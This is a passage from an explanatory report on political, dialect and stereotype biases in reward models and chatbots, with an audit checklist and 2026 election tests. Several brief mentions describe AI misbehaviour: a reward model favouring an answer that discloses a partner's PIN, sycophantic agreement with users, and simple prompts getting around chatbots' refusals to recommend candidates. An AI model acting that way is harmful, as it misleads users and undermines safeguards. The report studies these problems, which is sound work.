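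Left-leaning raters were the obvious explanation, so Fulay and colleagues ran a second experiment without preference data. They trained base models of three sizes as reward models on four datasets of true and false statements, covering everyday facts, science, Wikipedia entries and questions that tend to elicit false answers. They removed the small amount of political content they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher.

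The differences between topics don't fit very well with the explanation that the left-leaning statements were more often true, though that is plausible for climate change. By the coefficients in the researchers' regression, the models trained on truth leaned furthest left on labour unions, about 3.5 times as far as on climate change, and they leaned right on taxation and the death penalty. The preference-trained models leaned about as far left on animal rights, which is mostly a question of values, as on climate change.

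GPT-3.5's wording of the statements may also have contributed. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market and waste money. Both are on the same topic, but the first is more positive in tone, and a reward model might score it higher for that reason alone. Fulay and colleagues checked whether wording could explain the lean by training a simple model that used only sequences of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the everyday facts but not for the other three datasets, though a model that simple could easily miss tone.

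The base models may also have learned from their training text to associate factual writing with left-leaning positions, but Fulay and colleagues didn't identify the cause. Their second experiment shows that a reward model can lean left without left-leaning raters, although raters may have contributed to the lean in the first three models.

Elle's audit seems to support the opposite conclusion. It tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and compared the results with answers from 60 demographic groups. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The models also ranked the groups similarly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. Agreement was high for income (0.91) and political party (0.83) but much lower for education (0.42) and region (0.45), the two attributes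 in the main finding.

Both studies included the reward model UltraRM-13b, so different choices of model can't fully explain the contrast. The prompts also differed. Fulay and colleagues scored political statements, while Elle's prompts listed a question with all its options before each answer. Elle tried other formats on only one question.

The measures matter more, because both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose that 90% of liberals, 10% of conservatives and 55% of Southerners with little schooling support a policy, and a reward model's scores translate into 60% support. The model scores the left-leaning answer higher, as Fulay and colleagues found, but its distribution is closest to the Southerners', as Elle found.

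Elle's ranking of groups may also arise because the reward models barely distinguish between the options. Such a model produces a nearly flat distribution, which is closest to the most divided group whichever way the model leans. This could explain why groups with more extreme political views were among those the models matched poorly. An auditor can test this explanation by adding a dummy model that scores every option equally. If the groups rank in the same order for the dummy, the ranking reflects how divided each group is rather than whose opinions the reward model favours.

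### What the starting model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number, then train the result on comparisons. The reward model starts this training with most of what the language model learned from its original text.

Christian and colleagues tested whether the starting model affects the values in the finished reward model. They took ten leading open reward models from RewardBench, a standard benchmark that checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Six were built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma. They used 27 phrasings to ask each model for the best thing in the world and another 27 to ask for the worst. They then compared the ranks of 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency (individual goals, as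 in "freedom" and "success") or communion (relationships, as in "love" and "family").

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found an example in two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Freedom", and the Gemma-based one to variations of "Love".

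"Freedom against love" slightly exaggerates the contrast. The ten highest-scoring answers of the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models the averages were 3.67 and 2.33, so communion words were more common there too.

The questions about the worst thing are a useful control, because a model might score a word highly whatever the question. The researchers also tested words for five moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, both when asked for the best thing and when asked for the worst, so the higher ranking hardly shows that they value authority more.

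To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues looked at the language models underneath. The original Llama and Gemma models differed in the same direction in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, even before any post-training. The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as a reward, using the relationship behind DPO. If $p$ is the probability that Gemma gives to a word and $q$ is the probability that Llama gives to it, the word's score is

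$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor prevents words that neither model would use from dominating the results. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Existing reward models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same data and settings for both. They later added Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and examined two reward models that other researchers had trained on far more data.

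| Starting models | Comparisons used in training | Difference between agency and communion rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork dataset) | Narrowed early, then levelled off without closing |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback dataset) | Shrank with more data; about 100,000 needed to mitigate it |
| Qwen against either | 106,000 (Unified Feedback dataset) | Did not close |
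| Llama and Gemma, trained by others | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The result in the last row may be partly due to the training method, which deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to generate text. Even so, no single amount of data is safe for every starting model. Anthropic's early public dataset, with about 169,000 comparisons, exceeds the 100,000 mark for Llama and Gemma, but that is not evidence about Qwen or about values other than these two.

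This is the best evidence so far on where a reward model's values come from, because the data stayed the same while the starting model changed. But the models in the controlled runs had only two or three billion parameters, and the answers were single words. The researchers also didn't measure whether the raters themselves cared more about freedom or love, so when two reward models converge, it may be on the raters' values or on some quirk of the dataset.

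### Why a skewed reward doesn't convict the raters

Suppose that raters split evenly between the cash and shelter answers, but the reward model inherits a gap of 0.2 in favour of the shelter. At $\beta = 5$, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give the shelter answer 73% of the time after training. If the reference model comes from the same family as the reward model and already gives the shelter answer 60% of the time, the figure rises to 80%, because the family's lean affects both the starting point and the reward. Someone who saw only the result might blame the raters and hire a new panel, which wouldn't help.

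Pooling can also make a reward depart from what most raters want, because it ranks answers roughly by Borda count. Before blaming the raters, an auditor should check their choices on the audit pairs, collecting them if necessary. If the raters are balanced and the reward isn't, the auditor should next retrain the reward model on the same comparisons from a different starting model.

Another option is to score the preference pairs before and after preference training. *SEAL* (2024) did this with a reward model and sorted the pairs into four groups.

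| Before training | After training | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the raters' label | Still agreed | 48% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% |
| Disagreed | Still disagreed | 18% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% |

Agreement rose from 56% to 74%. The 48% in the first row is unimpressive, since random guessing would match about half of the labels. The third row is more useful for an audit. A separate language model agreed with the raters on only 34% of those pairs, compared with 86% in the first row, so some of the labels that the reward model never learned may be errors or matters of taste.

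### When matched pairs don't match

A matched pair can reveal political bias only if its two texts differ in their politics and in nothing else that affects the score. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. It also found biases related to the order of answers and to the styles of particular language models. If the left-leaning texts are longer or sound more like a particular chatbot, the effect of length or style on the score could be mistaken for political bias.

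*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. The researchers took 1,843 RewardBench examples in mainstream English and used grammar and spelling rules to translate the prompts and both answers into African American Language. On the translated examples, the models' accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average, a statistically significant drop for 12 of the 17. In one example, a reward model correctly favoured a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured the answer that disclosed the PIN when the request was in African American Language.

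When Mire and colleagues compared each mainstream answer with its translation into African American Language, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The results were mixed for 2,365 pairs in which people had translated genuine African American Language into mainstream English. Six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the African American Language version higher, and two showed no significant difference.

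The African American Language texts were translations in the first set, and the mainstream texts were translations in the second. A reward model that marks down anything that sounds translated would tend to favour the original each time, and speakers had rated the naturalness of some of the rule-based translations at only 3 out of 5. Another weakness is that the researchers scored the human-written pairs without a prompt, which is an unusual input for a reward model. The loss of accuracy is a more convincing sign of worse service because both answers in each comparison were translations, though clumsy translation could explain part of that loss too.

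An audit can also miss bias when it averages results across categories. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Misaligned by Reward*, converted existing tests of social bias, safety and ethics into pairs and ran them on 27 models. One test pairs a stereotypical continuation of a short text with an anti-stereotypical one. On this test, the reward model Skywork-8B looked almost perfectly neutral overall but was far from neutral within the categories. The percentages below convert the paper's log-odds into shares of pairs.

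| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the opposite. On race, seven favoured stereotypes and seven favoured the opposite. The religion figure for Skywork-8B is uncertain because it is based on only 78 pairs, so chance alone could move it by about 11 points in either direction.

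Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. ArmoRM-8B scored sentences about men and women almost identically when only the pronoun changed, yet it favoured the gender stereotype in about 67% of pairs, the most of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail. The tests measure different things, so a model can give similar scores to "he" and "she" and still score a text higher when the woman in it behaves as the stereotype predicts.

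A reward model that avoids stereotypes can end up favoring irrelevant text. One model, InternLM2-7B, scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. Adding an explicit instruction to continue the text lowered the share to about 13%. An auditor who used only one of these prompts could have judged the model very unreliable or fairly sound, depending on the prompt.

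Reward models that score well on benchmarks still need these tests. Across the 24 models with published RewardBench results, the benchmark score correlated strongly with accuracy on safety and ethics (0.80) but not with the size of the gender bias in the pronoun test (−0.09). The starting model's family predicted stereotype avoidance better than benchmark rank did. This fits the findings of Christian and colleagues, although the comparison was only observational.

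### When an AI judge replaces the reward model

An AI judge's skewed verdict can come from the judge's original training text, the post-training its developer gave it, or the written criteria it applies. The project's raters may not be the cause, since a project that uses an AI judge may not have any.

The results on Llama and Gemma matter for judges because the difference was already present in the language models before anyone turned them into reward models. A developer who prompts such a model to act as a judge also skips the additional training on comparisons that narrowed the difference. Christian and colleagues didn't test whether a judge's verdicts follow its word probabilities, so it is an inference that the difference carries over to judges. That inference fits the finding by Occhipinti and colleagues that models judging text without demographic instructions came closest to White,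 college-educated raters.

Written criteria give the developer a control that ordinary reward models lack, but that control may be weak. Elle added prompts telling reward models to answer as a member of a given group, and found that this did not reliably improve how well they matched that group. Language models trained to follow instructions may respond better. The developer can find out only by running the audit with and without the criteria and checking whether the verdicts move in the intended direction.

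A judge that writes out its reasoning may reach different verdicts on different runs, so the auditor should repeat each comparison and report a win rate. The auditor should also show the judge each pair in both orders. A second judge from another model family helps, because two judges built on the same starting model could agree for the same bad reason. If the judge runs on another company's service, the auditor should repeat the tests whenever that company updates the model, since an update could change the reward even if the criteria stay the same. A generative reward model like the one for Nemotron 3 Nano needs both these checks and those for a trained reward model, because it writes out its reasoning like a judge but also learns from human comparisons.

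### A short audit

1. Choose the differences that matter for the product, and decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable at the β that training will use.
2. Write pairs in the format of real prompts, matching length, tone and quality. For dialects and cultural questions, have people from the relevant group write or check both texts.
3. Include controls, such as a reversed question, an irrelevant answer and a dummy model that scores everything equally.
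4. Ask some questions twice, with the user expressing opposite views, and check whether the gap between the answers follows the user.
5. Report each category separately, with its number of pairs and margin of error, and repeat the test with several prompt wordings.
6. Where a gap exceeds the limit, compare it with the raters' own choices, then retrain on the same data from a different starting model.

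A reward model could pass all of these checks and still produce a skewed assistant. The reference model may already be skewed, which an audit of the reward model alone won't detect. Optimisation also tries far more answers than an auditor can write, and may find strange ones that score highly. Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train an assistant with any of the reward models they tested.

Opposing preferences can cancel out when pooled, so equal scores don't prove that the raters were indifferent. The scores also can't show whether the company's instructions were fair, because a reward model that follows them faithfully will pass any test based on the same instructions.

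## Testing whether training moved the model's opinions

To find out whether training moved a model's opinions, a developer has to ask the same questions of the versions saved after each training stage and compare their answers with those of a specified population. An audit of the reward model can't establish which opinions the finished model will express.

In an invented example, 55% of the public gives the more liberal answer to a survey question about taxes. The base model gives that answer 50% of the time, the version trained on example answers 68%, and the version then trained on preferences 72%. Training on example answers therefore accounts for 18 points of the 22-point shift, and preference training for only 4. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would miss this and might blame the whole shift on the raters who compared answers. Someone who tested only the final model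 would find it 17 points away from the public but wouldn't learn why.

### The survey test of 2023

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave researchers a standard way to make such comparisons. They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on subjects from guns to privacy, to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public and with 60 demographic groups. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the letter of each option, rather than collecting written answers. They measured similarity with the alignment score that Elle later applied to reward models, where 1 means a perfect match. They call a model's average score over all questions its representativeness.

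By this measure, all 60 groups resembled the public more closely than any model did. Base models came closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The scores below are for one base model and one tuned model.

| Respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
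| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matches every group in the table less well than the base model does, but the drop is smaller for liberals than for conservatives. The usual summary, that tuning moved the models toward liberals, is therefore true only in relative terms. The two models may not be a true before-and-after pair, because Santurkar and colleagues had to classify models from incomplete public descriptions.

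Much of the general loss probably comes from the tuned model's near-certainty. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people disagree. If the public splits 60–40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority's answer has an alignment of 0.6, while one that chooses each answer half the time has 0.9. This advantage for evenly spread answers may also inflate the base models' scores. The smaller of OpenAI's two, ada, scored 0.822 with moderates against davinci's 0.792. This is easier to explain if ada's answers were closer to an even spread than if it had a better grasp of public opinion.

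The best-known number from the study is that text-davinci-003 expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden, which is one model's answer about one politician. Separately, the same model usually gave a single option 99% probability. Neither figure measures how often language models side with majority opinion. On contentious topics, the model's answers came closest to the most common answer among liberals and moderates. If 70% of liberals back a policy and a model always supports it, the model has exaggerated liberal opinion, even though it would look like a good match if judged only by which side it took.

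Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resembled the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young and had degrees. Almost none of the contractors were over 65, and the models represented that age group's opinions poorly. This suggests that the contractors may have influenced the models' opinions, but the resemblance is in age, ethnicity and education, not recorded political views, and OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its production models. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, so tuning on human feedback doesn't always produce a large shift.

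### Pretraining or post-training

Newer studies disagree about whether the lean comes from pretraining, the text-prediction stage that produces the base model, or from post-training, the stage that follows. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) attribute it mostly to post-training. They asked the base and tuned versions of three models policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Each version answered every question ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first, and they kept the most frequent answer. They placed the models on a scale built from voters' answers. On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.

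| Model | Leftward shift after tuning, 2022 questions | 2024 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

All three tuned versions ended up near the average strong Democrat. The base models started near the centre, except Llama's, which was already between weak and strong Democrats on the 2022 questions.

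The base models were central because they gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. A model that hardly understood the questions could produce the same mix. Their answers were at least fairly stable, since more than 85% stayed the same when the options changed places. (The researchers dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first.)

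In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) attribute more influence on models' opinions to pretraining. They used language models to classify documents from the training data of three open models as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Data | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
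| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Imitation data | Tuning OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data | Tuning OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every row. The classifier may understate the gap, because on a test set of news articles it missed more of the left-leaning articles than of the right-leaning ones. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also showed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents for three of the pretraining datasets.

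The researchers then had the models agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice tools, each in 72 versions. Most base models already leaned the same way as the tuned ones, though more weakly, for instance toward environmental protection and a larger welfare state. Across eight policy areas, the correlation between a model's positions and those in its training data averaged 0.88. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.91 between the base model and its late pretraining data, and 0.96 between the version trained on example answers and those answers. Ceron and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining had already established the match.

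However, a correlation doesn't measure how strongly a model holds its positions. If a tuned model took the same positions as its base model but four times as strongly, both would correlate equally well with the data. The pretraining datasets also resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's positions would probably match another model's data about as well as they match its own. Ceron and colleagues warn that their result doesn't establish a cause.

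The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Ceron and colleagues measured the direction of a model's positions, which pretraining appears to set. Aldahoul and colleagues measured how far the positions lie from the centre, and that distance grows during post-training. Both results would follow if pretraining gave a model a weak lean and post-training strengthened it. This would also fit Shapira and colleagues' proof that preference optimisation amplifies traits already present in the reference model.

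The results for Qwen and Falcon don't fit this account very well. Aldahoul and colleagues kept only the most frequent answer to each question, so a slight but steady lean in a base model should have shown up as a strong one. Neither base model showed a strong lean. Either they had no steady lean on American policy questions, or the prompt failed to bring it out.

### Why tuned against base doesn't isolate human preferences

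Even a large, undisputed gap between a base model and its tuned version would be weak evidence about the people who compare answers, because the model is trained to imitate example answers before preference training begins. In OLMo 3, the imitation data are more lopsided than the preference data. Their positions are significantly stronger than those in the pretraining data in five of the eight policy areas, compared with three for the preference data. For that model, the example answers seem a more likely cause of a gap than the comparisons.

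The ratio of 4.46 for preference data is hard to interpret anyway, because a count of left-leaning documents doesn't measure how much further left the preferred answers lean than the rejected ones. If both answers in a pair lean left to the same degree, DPO on that pair doesn't push the model's politics in either direction.

Preferences can also come from an AI judge instead of people. A model that has learned to follow instructions may respond quite differently to "pretend you are a U.S. voter" than a base model, which just continues the text. Ceron and colleagues give this as a reason for the weak signal from their base models. Some apparent changes of opinion could therefore be a new ability to express an opinion on request.

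Experiments have shown that preference data can move a model's opinions when a researcher designs the data to do so. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used statements from English-language party manifestos to build a left-leaning and a right-leaning training set of 20,000 examples each. In the left-leaning set, the preferred response to a left-wing statement was agreement and the rejected response was disagreement. The right-leaning set reversed this. They used DPO to tune Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 3.5 on each set, and both models moved in the intended direction on most policy issues. The models moved further to the right than to the left because they had started out left of centre.

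The researchers also asked the models for opinionated summaries of political topics. The models trained on right-wing positions leaned left least often, and those trained on left-wing positions leaned left most often. Nearly all the models still leaned left overall, so the training had weakened their original lean in free text but had not replaced it.

This shows what preference training can do, but it used extreme data in which every example was political and pushed in one direction. In OLMo 3's preference data, only about 2.3% of documents have any political lean. Ali and colleagues found only modest differences between models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, though they didn't test political positions.

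A cleaner test, which none of these studies ran, would train three copies of a model saved after imitation. The first would learn from human comparisons as collected, the second from the same data without the political prompts, and the third from the same pairs, with a panel that matches the population making the political choices. All three would then answer the same survey. If the first copy moved left and the second did not, the political comparisons would be responsible. If both moved equally, the cause would have to be less direct, such as a tone that raters like and that is also more common in left-leaning text. A difference between the first and third copies would point to the choice of raters.

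### Forced choices and free answers

Most of these results come from making a model choose an option. Tam (2026) argues in *The Neutral Mask* that this method may create the left lean that researchers report. A questionnaire that allows only "agree" or "disagree" gives a model no way to answer that there are arguments on both sides. The model's default choices may then match progressive positions even if it would never produce them unprompted.

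Tam gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B 84 unfinished sentences to complete, most of them about politics, history or science. The base model usually completed the political ones in a partisan voice, but the side varied. For example, it described abortion access as a right and Medicare for All as a disaster. The tuned version responded to every political prompt with a neutral description or several perspectives. In free text, training seemed to make the model's political voice more uniform and careful more than it moved it to the left.

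The tuned model still contained partisan material. Earlier work had used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. On Tam's prompts, scores along this direction spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the tuned one. Tam also identified five internal features that respond to partisan talking points, such as attacks on Biden. They were occasionally active in the base model and never in the tuned one. Artificially strengthening two of them made the base model's text partisan but left the tuned model's text balanced. In the earlier work, however, shifting the tuned model's internal activity along the overall direction did change its stance. Tam concludes that training disconnected the model's partisan knowledge from its answers without deleting it, so the neutrality could be fragile.

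Tam tested a single small model and chose the five features by reading the tweets that activated them most. The direction also came from the tuned model, so Tam acknowledges that the base model's score along it doesn't show whether that model leaned left or right. The narrower range is still decent evidence that training made the model's responses to different prompts more alike.

The lean sometimes persists in free text. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) also criticises forced-choice tests and adds three other methods. He compared models' wording with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, examined the models' policy recommendations, and measured how positively they wrote about politicians. All the methods placed most chatbots on the left. Santurkar and colleagues had left open whether their multiple-choice results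 would carry over to conversation, and Rozado's results suggest that they often do. Forced choice also occurs in real use, such as when a model serves as an AI judge.

How models rank from left to right clearly depends on the test. Aldahoul and colleagues asked a larger set of 43 models to answer as a voter, a member of the House of Representatives or a Supreme Court justice. As voters, all the models they placed on the scale were on the Democratic side. As legislators, the models covered nearly the whole range between the parties on the main partisan dimension. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most liberal when it answered as a voter and among the most conservative when it voted on bills. The questions changed along with the role, so the role may not explain the whole reversal.

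Smaller changes in wording matter less. When the researchers rephrased the voter prompt or dropped the instruction to pretend, answers agreed with the original ones at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7. They consider the positions "essentially invariant" to the verb in the prompt, which seems a little too strong, because a kappa of 0.7 means about 15% of answers changed if support and opposition are equally common. When the prompt asked for an answer "as an LLM", several models refused to take a position.

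Averages over issues can also mislead. In the same study, Mistral Large gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion and strongly conservative ones on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters. A reward model that favored left-wing answers in general should produce a more even pattern, so an audit by issue is more useful for finding the cause than an overall average.

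### Chatbots in 2026

Tests of finished products can't show which training stage caused a political lean, but they come closer to what users see. Schaul (2026) tested six current models in June for the *Washington Post* article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* He asked each model more than two dozen political questions, limited the answers to 30 words, and marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments, as reported in The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

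| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 (Elon Musk's SpaceX) | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave only one exclusively right-leaning answer, and Gemini gave both sides in the other 93% of cases. OpenAI objected that it couldn't replicate the findings, and Anthropic said Claude normally has more room for context. The 30-word limit on answers makes balance harder, but Gemini usually managed it under the same limit. The limit can explain why answers were one-sided more often than usual, but not why the models differed so much or why the one-sided answers nearly always leaned left.

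Schaul took his questions from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, who showed chatbot answers to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans. According to Andrew Hall, one of those researchers, people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. If he is right, a panel that resembled the American public would probably have rewarded balance. One-sided answers would then be a sign that the raters were unrepresentative, that they judged something other than balance, or that the lean came from another part of training.

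Developers' own tests can give different results because they measure something else. A news summary, *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"*, describes an evaluation in which Anthropic gave models paired requests, one from a left-leaning and one from a right-leaning perspective, and graded how even-handedly they responded. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. These models are older than those Schaul tested, but a model could also do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, it might write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax on request, but support the tax when asked a neutral question about it.

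Tests on the 2026 midterm elections show how much a model's political answers depend on the product around it. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports on a study by the design studio Convovo, which used the developer interface (API) to ask two models about nearly 500 races. Convovo instructed them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The consumer versions of both chatbots declined to answer the same question, though Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said that simple prompts could get around these refusals.

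When Parikh turned off web search for 30 races, GPT-6.1 Sol still chose Democrats in 24 of them and a Republican in one, but Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. Grok's earlier preference for Republicans apparently came from what it searched for and found, including a Christian conservative voter guide that appeared in 39% of its original answers. This may help to explain why Grok leaned left in Schaul's test and so far right in Convovo's. Parikh said that GPT's preference was "in the weights", the numbers a model learns in training. The result rules out search as the main cause of that preference, but it doesn't show whether the preference came from pretraining, imitation or preference training, since all three change the weights.

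OpenAI objected that an API test with such a prompt doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Anthropic made a similar objection to a study of chatbots' accuracy about elections, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The study's researchers replied that they had compared Claude's answers through the API and the chatbot and found them similar.

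*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), tested ChatGPT on people's own accounts. Just before the election, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension that asked ChatGPT political questions, with its memory of past conversations switched on and off. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Two AI models rated the answers' slant. Any political bias in their ratings would tend to affect answers with and without memory in the same way, so the difference between the two is more reliable than any overall rating.

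The researchers repeated the test about a week after the election, with the questions put in the past tense. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that 34 of 616 answers named a better match for the user's priorities, and that most of these favoured Democrats. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but afterwards none did. OpenAI may also have changed the model, but the missing citations suggest that a temporary safeguard had been holding back the recommendations. Anyone who tests a chatbot should therefore record the date, how they accessed it, and whether search and memory were on.

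Political pressure seems to have had little effect on most chatbots, at least in an earlier round of tests that included Claude Sonnet 4. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that only Grok, of seven chatbots given partisan quizzes, changed noticeably as Washington's politics shifted.

### Other countries and languages

Santurkar and colleagues compared models only with Americans, and they caution that their conclusions may not apply elsewhere. Training may bring a model closer to the opinions of every country while increasing its bias towards one of them. If its alignment with Americans rises from 0.70 to 0.80 and its alignment with Indians rises from 0.70 to 0.74, a gap of 0.06 has opened between them. Detecting this requires running the stage-by-stage comparison against several national surveys, since a test against one country or a global average would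 show only an improvement.

Much of the evidence on other countries comes from tests of finished models. Zhang and colleagues compared models with people in five countries and found that the models leaned toward secular and self-expression values. In Denmark, researchers gave popular models a newspaper's candidate quiz from the 2022 election. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice* (2026) reports that the models came out in the centre or left of it and tended to favour certain parties. Ceren Budak, a professor at the University of Michigan, told Schaul that the data behind AI models tend to reflect the values of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Such a bias would affect the base model before raters saw any answers.

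Weeber and colleagues tested 15 tuned models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, and analysed the six whose answers stayed reasonably stable across different wordings. Overall, the models' political positions in the other languages didn't differ significantly from those in English. Average political views vary considerably between European countries, so this suggests that the models don't adopt local opinions when people use the local language. They did differ on a few single issues, such as environmental protection, which they supported more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian.

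When Weeber and colleagues then trained two models on English manifestos, the models' opinions shifted almost equally in all five languages. A developer who hires English-speaking raters for a multilingual model may also be shaping the political opinions it gives German and Italian users. If training in other languages has the same effect, which the researchers didn't test, hiring German raters wouldn't give Germans a model of their own, because their preferences would mix with everyone else's. The five languages are all Western and have plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for Arabic or Chinese.

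### No agreed neutral point

Calling a model biased implies a neutral position from which it departs. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore avoid the term and report where models stand relative to particular groups of people. The choice of reference point matters a lot. In their data, the median American voter is at about 0.30 on a scale where the average strong Democrat is at 0 and the average strong Republican is at 1. A model at 0.5, halfway between the parties, would be about as far to the right of the median voter as a model at 0.1 is to the left.

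Another common idea of neutrality is presenting both sides, but this has its own difficulties. Gemini was the only model in Schaul's test to offer an argument for using the American military to conquer new territory for resources. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a balanced answer would misrepresent the facts or treat basic rights as negotiable. Some scholars Schaul cites argue that a middle position is itself political and tends to benefit the stronger side.

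A developer can still measure how far training moved a model's opinions. People who disagree about where the model ought to be can agree on whether training moved it from 0.30 to 0.05 on that scale, because that is a factual question. They need a neutral point only when they decide whether to move it back.

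## Measuring whether the model divides its users

A model can push its users apart without any overall political lean by telling each of them that their existing views are right, and a clear lean may not change users' opinions. The best-understood link between preference training and division is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when accuracy or good judgment calls for something else.

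### From raters' approval to flattery

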